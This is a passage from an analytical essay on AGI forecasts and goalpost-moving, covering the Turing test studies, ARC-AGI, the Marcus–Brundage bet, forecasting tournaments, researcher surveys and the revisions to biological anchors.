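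Companies' spending is more informative, though harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to spend less on data centres than its largest rivals, and Patel asked Amodei why a company that expected a country of geniuses so soon would hold back. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure of the technology but not of the revenue, which might take one to five years longer. Companies have to order data centres a year or two ahead, he said, and Anthropic could go bankrupt if it planned its purchases for mid-2027 and the geniuses came in mid-2028. This answer is coherent, and it shows that he takes a year's delay seriously, which the sentence on Anthropic's website does not convey. He then risked embarrassment by predicting that AI would very probably bring in trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030.

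Some predictions by company leaders have come true. In 2023, Amodei predicted that in three years AI systems would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel later told Amodei that the prediction had been right, though Patel had expected such a system to automate much more office work than it did. Company leaders also see results months before the public, and METR's report on Anthropic supports the claim that progress there has sped up. Progress was also faster than expected by Greenblatt, who has no AI company to raise money for.

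Publishing predicted dates is useful even when they turn out wrong, because governments need warning. A company that kept its expectations private would be harder to criticize but no more honest. Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. If critics treat every missed date as fraud, company lawyers will advise against giving specific dates.

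## Sceptics who raise the bar for AGI

Sceptics of AGI seldom announce dates, so critics accuse them of changing the standard for AGI instead. According to these critics, when AI passes a test of intelligence, sceptics dismiss the test as poor and name a harder one. This is sometimes an evasion, but some tests really are poor, and people often find this out only when a machine passes them.

### The AI effect

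People stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a habit researchers call the "AI effect". *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, describes critics who responded to each new ability, such as playing good checkers, with "that's not thinking". In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the theorem "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said he had been defining intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet.

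Hofstadter also changed his mind for a sound reason. In the same 1979 book, he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter concluded that chess needed less general intelligence than he had thought, and hardly anyone now believes he should have called Deep Blue intelligent instead.

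The term "AGI" became popular partly because of the same disappointment. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, it caught on among researchers who thought that projects such as Deep Blue had narrowed their field to single tasks.

### When a test stops being a good proxy

People use the small sample of behaviour that a test measures to infer much broader abilities. This works for humans because their abilities are correlated. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually also question a client and notice when a story is inconsistent. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine that scores well on such an exam may be unable to do what a person with the same score could. It may have learned the answers from its training data.

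Suppose someone gives a new model a 20% chance of having some general ability. They expect a model with the ability to pass a test 90% of the time and a model without it to pass 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise the 20% to 69%. If they then discover a shortcut that lets models without the ability pass 60% of the time, the same pass should raise it only to 27%. A sceptic who plays down a result is in effect claiming that such a shortcut exists, and needs some evidence for it besides their surprise that the model passed.

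A sceptic can therefore legitimately replace a test under three conditions:

1. They gave the reason before the result, or the reason explains the result independently. For example, the questions were in the training data, or the model fails easier versions of the same task.
2. They hold people to the same bar. A test that most people fail cannot show that AI falls short of ordinary human intelligence.
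3. They record that AI passed the old test, along with any prediction of their own that it would not.

Having a reason in advance is the easiest of these to fake, because philosophers have objected to nearly every test of machine intelligence and a sceptic can usually borrow an old objection. An objection counts for more if the sceptic already held it and had never treated the test as decisive.

### The Turing test

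In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Machines reached that level about 25 years later than he predicted.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game much as Turing described it. Each participant chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the human. One group of participants consisted of undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and the other was recruited online. The study tested two of the systems, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with and without instructions to adopt a particular human character and writing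 style. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a baseline.

| System | Interrogators chose the AI | Interrogators chose the real person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

The two researchers published an expanded version in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026, with a replication that used 15-minute conversations. By then, Bergen had come to describe the test as increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. He said the models had won by making mistakes as a human would, and he doubted that Turing had this kind of ability in mind. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*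 reports Mitchell's view that the test reveals more about human assumptions than about intelligence.

The reasons for doubting the Turing test came first, although the sceptics' position looks like the AI effect. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up stored replies. Jones and Bergen acknowledged the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), when interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games and real people to be human in 66%. Those interrogators relied mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional cues. Mitchell made her argument in *Science* in August 2024.

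The results themselves also support the objection. ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, although no reasonable measure of intelligence would rate them as equal. GPT-4.5's score halved when it was not given a persona, though its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same. A defender of the test could reply that playing a part well takes intelligence, and that Turing called the test an imitation game. Bergen answers that the models could appear human but were worse at working out what that would require.

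The same bar applies to people. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human instead of the real person 73% of the time, but nobody concluded that the people they rejected couldn't think.

Whether AI has passed the Turing test depends on the version. GPT-4.5 met Turing's own standard easily, and GPT-4 had arguably met it a year earlier in a simpler format. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators talked to one partner at a time and judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time. Metaculus's two-hour version is much harder, but it dates from 2020, so forecasters who insist on it have not raised the bar in response to these results.

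### ARC-AGI and its successors

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and argued that a high score on a familiar task may reflect only practice. To test the idea, he built a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. He has since released two successors, and the essay *Summits and Goalposts* (2026) describes how the series developed.

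| Version | What it was meant to test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Learning a new rule from a few examples | About 5% in 2019, about 80% in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (early 2025) | Interpreting symbols, combining rules, and knowing when a rule applies | Low single digits at first, approaching human level about a year later |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring an unfamiliar interactive environment, modelling it, setting goals and planning | In spring 2026, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 |

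OpenAI's o3 achieved the late-2024 score, the first above the human baseline. Chollet reported the result but wrote that passing the test did not amount to AGI. He had some reason to think so before o3, because a 2020 competition had shown that a shortcut, brute-force search through possible programs, could solve about half of the puzzles. He also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. Early models scored far below 30%.

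*Summits and Goalposts* argues that ARC-AGI is a progressive research programme in Lakatos's sense because each version defines in advance what a missing ability would look like. Sceptics who only deny that each new success counts as intelligence make no such commitment.

The defence is mostly right but relies too heavily on the low early scores. Chollet's team looks for puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard, so AI is bound to score low on a new version at first. If a designer tries a hundred kinds of puzzle and keeps the three that AI fails, the published score will be near zero even if AI can solve the other 97. Chollet's prediction about o3 was therefore less risky than Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune, because Chollet had helped to choose the puzzles that would test it.

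How long each version lasts is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-2 about one, which suggests that AI's remaining gaps in this kind of reasoning are getting easier to close. ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of task, and the spring scores come from models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced with stronger ones.

Chollet did describe ARC in 2019 as a measure of human-like general fluid intelligence, and adding "AGI" to its name in 2024 encouraged people to expect that whatever passed it would be AGI. To that extent he lowered the significance of a pass. But he has also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard is demanding, because a machine could outperform people at nearly everything and still fail it because of a few odd blind spots. People have blind spots too, such as optical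 illusions. Still, AI could meet the standard, so Chollet differs from a sceptic who will never be satisfied.

### Gary Marcus's tasks

Marcus has published two lists of tasks, which make his claims easier to check than those of most sceptics. The first appeared in his 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, after Musk predicted AGI by 2029. Marcus listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered to bet $100,000. Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Others joined Marcus's side and raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not reply.

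The second list came on 30 December 2024 in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets the terms. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he pays $20,000 to charity, and if he wins, Marcus pays $2,000. At those odds Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20/22), so a loss would count heavily against his stated confidence.

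Any scorecard is provisional until a panel decides the bet after the deadline. The result will depend largely on how many errors the judges tolerate.

| Task | List | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and characters' motives | Both | Probably within reach, no accepted demonstration |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the text | Both | Probably met if a few errors are allowed |
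| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Both | Length met, "bug-free" not shown |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Both | Very probably met |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | 2022 | Unmet |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality with nothing invented | 2024 | Quality probably met, reliability disputed |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | 2024 | Quality probably met, reliability disputed |
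| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 | No accepted demonstration, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores count against it |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided | 2024 | Unmet |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | 2024 | Unmet |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries almost unaided | 2024 | Disputed |

The strongest evidence on proofs came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that Lean's community certified it the next day. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument drew on most of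 the last 50 years of number theory. Lean accepts a proof only if every result it uses is also proved in Lean's library or the submitted code, so the project had to translate a great deal of published mathematics into Lean.

The bet's version of the task is easier. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the task was narrowed to 20 papers from different areas whose background is mostly in formal libraries already, and AI must get all 20 right. Marcus and Brundage also asked the judges not to withhold credit just because nobody had tried a task, if AI could do it with around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of human effort.

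The coding task is harder to judge. AI can write programs much longer than 10,000 lines, but the task requires it to write 10,000 lines reliably without a single bug. If a programmer makes one mistake per 10,000 lines on average, and mistakes are independent, only about 37% of programs that long will have no bugs. For 99% to have none, the rate must fall to one mistake per million lines. Few human teams could claim that rate, so a literal reading of the task holds AI to a higher standard than people. The Lean proof is free of logical errors in this sense, but a computer checked it against a formal statement, and an expert guided the work.

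On a lenient reading, AI can now do six of the ten tasks in the bet: the film, the novel, the code, the proofs, the obituaries and the briefs. If "reliably" and "without hallucination" mean almost never making an error, the number may be as low as one. Marcus put the number at "approximately zero" in September, before the Riemann proof. Both counts are below the eight Brundage needs, and he has a year left.

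On the 2022 list, by contrast, a lenient judge would credit AI with four of the five tasks, enough for Musk to win, while a strict judge would credit it with only one. The dispute is more about how often AI fails than about what it can do at its best.

### Has Marcus moved his goalposts?

Marcus says he hasn't raised the bar for AGI. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he repeats his definition of AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond that of humans. He dates this definition to May 2023, but the same words appear in his 2022 letter, so he has used it for longer than he remembered.

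The tasks did get harder, though. Under the 2022 terms, AI could win by following films, understanding novels and formalizing proofs. Under the 2024 terms, it could do every task except the three of Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel calibre and still lose, because it would have done seven tasks and needed eight. Almost no human could meet that standard. Early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%, while Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of the five 2022 tasks before 2030. The later deadline explains some of that gap, but the harder tasks probably explain more.

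Marcus made the change openly. Brundage agreed to the terms before anyone knew the result, and both men said that some tasks were at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. They called eight successes strong evidence of generality but did not say that seven would show a lack of it. The bet also dropped cooking, which would be the hardest task for AI without better robots. In June 2024 Marcus had added to his 2022 offer a requirement that a single system do all the tasks. This made the offer stricter, even if "general" already implied it, but the later bet allows some tailoring for each task.

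On balance, Marcus's definition of AGI has not changed, while his lists of tasks have become harder in some ways and easier in others. He also makes short-term predictions that could fail. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. If, on a reasonable reading of its terms, he loses the bet he offered in 2022 before 2029, he should say so, whatever the outcome of his bet with Brundage.

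### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The method also relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and few other fields have anything similar. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory.

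Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as writing that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Because it was chosen beforehand, its solution can't be explained by AI picking off famous problems that happened to suit it, as earlier successes might have been. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution in 2035.

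Marcus's objections mostly meet the conditions for a legitimate redefinition. His 2024 bet required "little or no human involvement", and he says he predicted that year that formal checking would help AI more with mathematics than with other subjects. He also acknowledged the achievement. His comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess, while Claude also writes software and drafts contracts. We also can't conclude much about the future from the need for human help. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of guidance with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt.

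Despite their different conclusions, Yudkowsky and Marcus both think that AI is becoming very good at anything a computer can check. Yudkowsky thinks this includes improving AI, which would then lead to AI mastering everything else. Marcus thinks that computers cannot check most valuable work, such as work in medicine or business. How fast AI improves at tasks without automatic scoring will be better evidence for either view than AI proving another theorem.

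### Has AGI already arrived?

Some researchers think AGI has already arrived and sceptics have missed it because they keep raising the bar. In *Nature* in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. According to Longmire, an independent researcher who disagrees with them, they argue that intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, so AGI does not require a human-like process, understanding, a body, agency or autonomy. Chen and colleagues accuse their opponents of a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

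Some of those exclusions are easy to defend. We don't examine a person's neurons before calling them intelligent, and a paralysed physicist who can't cook is no less intelligent for it. Leaving out autonomy is more controversial, because many AGI forecasts are about machines that do whole jobs by themselves, and OpenAI's charter includes "highly autonomous" in its definition.

Longmire objects that the definition has become empty, since existing systems satisfy it "by stipulation". This goes too far, because a chess program or a 2019 language model would still fail it. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave a better reply in 2023 to a similar claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had written that language models could perform competently at almost any information task. Marcus and Davis pointed to ordinary tasks that the models of the time did unreliably, such as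 writing someone's biography without inventing facts. That dispute is factual and can be settled one task at a time.

Much of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. *Summits and Goalposts* cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who argues that the term was more useful when AGI was far away. In 2006 it referred loosely to something much more capable than a spam filter. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

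Chen and colleagues may be right by their own definition, but that cannot rescue a forecast that someone made under a different one.

### Believers who lower the bar

In his essay on "AGI grief", Marcus accuses believers of moving the goalposts themselves. He says they have replaced tests of flexible thinking with economic ones, fitted the definition of AGI to whatever AI can already do, and discussed AGI at length without defining it. He points out that if $100 billion in profit were enough, the iPhone would have achieved AGI long ago.

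He is right that profit is a poor measure of intelligence. His objection to OpenAI's older standard, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is less convincing. He argues that companies could meet it with a separate specialist system for each job. They could, but that standard is still harder to meet than his own 2022 list, so it is odd to call it a retreat.

Both believers and sceptics have dropped physical tasks from their definitions of AGI. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test required a robot to make coffee in a stranger's home. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. This change lowered the bar because machines had failed, which is as suspect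 as raising it because they succeeded. It is harmless if people specify that they mean only cognitive tasks, as most forecasters now do, and don't count a cognitive system as fulfilling Minsky's prediction.

### Is the AGI programme degenerating?

Longmire (2026) develops these complaints into a theory, arguing that the search for AGI is a degenerating research programme in Lakatos's sense because its supporters change the definition to accommodate each failure and predict nothing new. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the essay for relying on AI-written prose, which Longmire had disclosed, but this doesn't affect whether his argument is right.

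Longmire describes four stages. Before 2020, AGI meant human-level ability across cognitive domains, and the Turing test was its benchmark. Language models then began to pass informal versions of the test but still reasoned badly, and Google DeepMind proposed graded levels of AGI. He considers this change legitimate because it led to measurable predictions. In 2024, he says, benchmarks stopped being informative, most companies' AI projects failed, and OpenAI adopted the economic definition in its charter. Finally, Chen and colleagues declared that AGI was here.

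Longmire's account of the history is weak. OpenAI published its definition in 2018, so it cannot have been a response to the failures of 2024. He also cites ARC-AGI-2 as a reaction to a benchmark that AI had beaten, but a harder test contradicts his thesis that believers lower the bar. His four stages combine the views of a critic of current methods, an AI company, an investment firm and some academics. Lakatos was describing scientists who share a hard core of beliefs. This group doesn't share one, so a looser definition from one member cannot show that another has retreated.

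The charge that the programme predicts nothing new is weaker still. People who expected fast progress from present methods forecast revenue, benchmark scores and time horizons, and several of their forecasts came true when more cautious forecasters had expected less. Longmire allowed that AI agents might revive the programme if they could work independently for long periods on genuinely new problems, and he gave a 20% to 25% chance of such a surprise within two years. AI has since completed week-long tasks and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These results are much closer to the surprise Longmire described than to stagnation, although sceptics can reply that the tasks resembled training exercises and that Alpöge steered the proof.

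His own theory has fared worse. He distinguishes "origination", which requires contact with reality, from "derivation", which rearranges learned patterns, and claims that current AI is capable only of derivation. One of his five predictions was that AI would plateau on unfamiliar problems. He counted it as confirmed because scores fell from 85% on ARC-AGI-1 to about 1% on ARC-AGI-2. Within about a year of ARC-AGI-2's release, however, the leading models were approaching human level on it. He could now cite ARC-AGI-3, but he would first have to record that the earlier confirmation had failed.

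The charge of moving the goalposts does fit anyone who relabels existing AI as AGI to rescue a forecast. Longmire also rightly asks sceptics what would change their minds. He names three results that would count against his own theory and gives each a probability of between 5% and 15% over the next few years. One is that better models alone reduce the failure rate of companies' AI projects to below 30%.

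## Forecasts of slow progress that were overtaken

Forecasters can also be wrong by expecting AI to take too long, but these errors are easier to overlook. Musk's prediction for 2025 failed when the year ended, whereas a forecast of AGI in 2060 can't be tested for decades unless the forecaster also made shorter-term predictions. Since 2021 several groups have made such predictions about benchmarks, competitions and individual tasks, and AI has reached many of these milestones earlier than predicted.

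### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's computer science research group at Berkeley started a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, a figure Steinhardt found surprisingly high.

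*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that AI scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark in June 2022, three years earlier than forecasters had expected. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, they expected 57.1% and AI scored 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasts were too confident as well as too low. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on resisting deliberately misleading images.

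The contest's software and timing explain little of the miss. Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, and the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which used software without that limit. The 50.3% result was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest and later co-authored *AI 2027*, called his MATH prediction "quite poor" and thought he would very probably have missed even with a wider range.

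Steinhardt thought he would have done worse than the contestants, so he published his own forecasts for 2023, with his reasons. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he found that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He also found that MATH scores had risen 18 points mostly for the reasons he had listed, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The Hypermind forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. Steinhardt had warned them that their median of 72.5% was too low, because he thought combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

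### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a record of unusual accuracy on short-term questions, and 89 experts. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, including four on AI achievements. The last column below shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

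| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability | Evidence in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to one |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to one |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to one |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to one |

Better language models contributed to all four results, so the results are not independent. Together they favour the experts by much less than the ratio of about 65 to one that independent results would give. The experts did badly too, giving these outcomes an average probability of only 24.6%.

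The superforecasters were not cautious about all technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

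Their AGI forecasts were much harder to test. In a forum post written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, but only five answered. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%. That is lower than the tournament's figure for 2050, although the survey defined AGI differently, included more people and offered no reward for accuracy. Forecasts that vary this much with the question and the group are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

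The institute published the superforecasters' errors prominently, even though its research relies on superforecasters. It also found no link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so people who predicted benchmark results well cannot cite the tournament as support for their wider views.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers the same questions several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares 738 responses from summer 2022 with 2,778 from October 2023. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. A separate group answered a question about automating every occupation.

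| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample probably does not explain the change.

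However, the researchers hardly changed their forecasts for particular tasks. For 32 tasks in both surveys, the median date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. If they had learned mainly that AI was about to master specific skills, those dates should have moved more. They may have come to believe that the skills would combine into general ability sooner, but the survey can't show whether that was their reason.

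The wording of the questions also affects the answers more than a year of news does. Half of the respondents gave a probability for fixed years, and the other half gave a year for fixed probabilities. In 2023 the first group put machines that could do every task 34 years away, and the second group put them 17 years away. Both figures are shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years, so opinion did shift, but the exact number means little.

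In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the researchers' predictions for individual tasks. By his admittedly subjective count, the 2016 respondents did well, with six milestones arriving earlier than they expected and six later. The 2022 respondents did terribly, with nine arriving earlier and none later. They predicted that AI would play poker at championship level in 2027, although it had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more milestones, which they had put four to ten years away, three months after the survey closed.

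Alexander suspects that many respondents named whatever delay sounded reasonable for a hard problem. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date for a task moved three years later, half the time that had passed. Someone who always predicts that a task is six years away will look accurate if asked six years before it happens, but foolish if asked a month before. This could explain why the same method worked in 2016 and failed in 2022.

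AI Impacts did well to keep the wording of its questions and even the milestones that AI had already passed. But most respondents differ between surveys, so few people have to explain an old answer.

### A Millennium Prize Problem, fourteen years early

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next project to follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute states in advance how it will settle most questions and links pay to accuracy.

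In the summer of 2025, experts forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which is what the question describes. The question stays formally open until the Clay institute reports that somebody has found a solution. If people did part of the work, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

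A 60% forecast of a solution by the end of 2040 is not wrong just because the solution came early. How surprised the experts should be depends on the probability they gave to the first year or so. Suppose each expert spread their probability evenly from July 2025 to the end of 2040. The median expert, at 60%, would then have given a solution by November 2026 about a 5% chance. An expert at 81% would have given it about 7%, and one at 30% just under 3%. On that assumption the proof was a large surprise to nearly everyone, and it favours the 81% forecast over the 30% forecast by 2.7 to one.

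The experts also compared three scenarios for AI in 2030. On average, they gave the slowest a 28% chance. In that scenario, AI does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. AI has already passed much of this scenario, with week-long programming tasks and the Riemann proof, although the scenario's clumsy household robots still seem realistic. The experts gave a 23% chance to the fastest scenario, in which AI can surpass the best human minds and workers.

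### What the panel expected in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

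The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. For a forecaster with the experts' figures, including the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century moves the median to about 2057. This is the date by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), estimated as halfway between 2050 and 2065.

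Within three weeks of the survey opening, AI had almost reached the level that the panel forecast for the end of 2026. The best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts had reason to forecast a longer horizon than they did. Their forecast implied that the horizon would double about every 216 days, slower than either trend METR had published in January. At METR's recent rate of 131 days, which it measured at 50% success, the horizon would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. If the 80% horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's latest trend suggests, it passed eight hours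 this autumn.

The survey also repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and raised their average about twice as much, which is how people who had underestimated progress should update. But about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

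### The parameter that sank biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast based on "biological anchors". She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when developers could afford that much computation, which gave a median date of about 2050.

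Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of Cotra's assumptions held up well, including the growth of spending on data centres. Her main error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed efficiency would grow about 30% a year, but it grew about 200% a year according to later data. Effective compute, which combines more hardware with better methods, therefore grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

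With steady growth, the waiting time is:

years = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth)

If the requirement is a trillion times what is available, the wait is 22 years at growth of 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times a year. Starting from 2020, those waits end in 2042 and 2032. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the two growth rates, measured in logarithms. Making the requirement ten times larger adds only one or two years.

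Cotra had based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition, then adjusted it towards slower progress. She wrote openly that she had spent less time on this part than on any other, which made the mistake easy to find. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research to her model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox later put newer growth figures into Davidson's version, the date became 2030.

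That result shows how sensitive the model is, but it doesn't show that the corrected model is right. The year 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, but AGI has not arrived to confirm it. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Astral Codex Ten replies in effect that using only the most plausible anchor hardly changes the answer, but nobody can settle the dispute until someone builds AGI.

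In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events, so she was largely revising her model. Her original forecast had given only about an 8% chance that developers could afford the necessary computation by 2030. If transformative AI arrives by then, that forecast will have failed badly, even if its structure was good.

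### Surprised by the benchmark, unmoved on AGI

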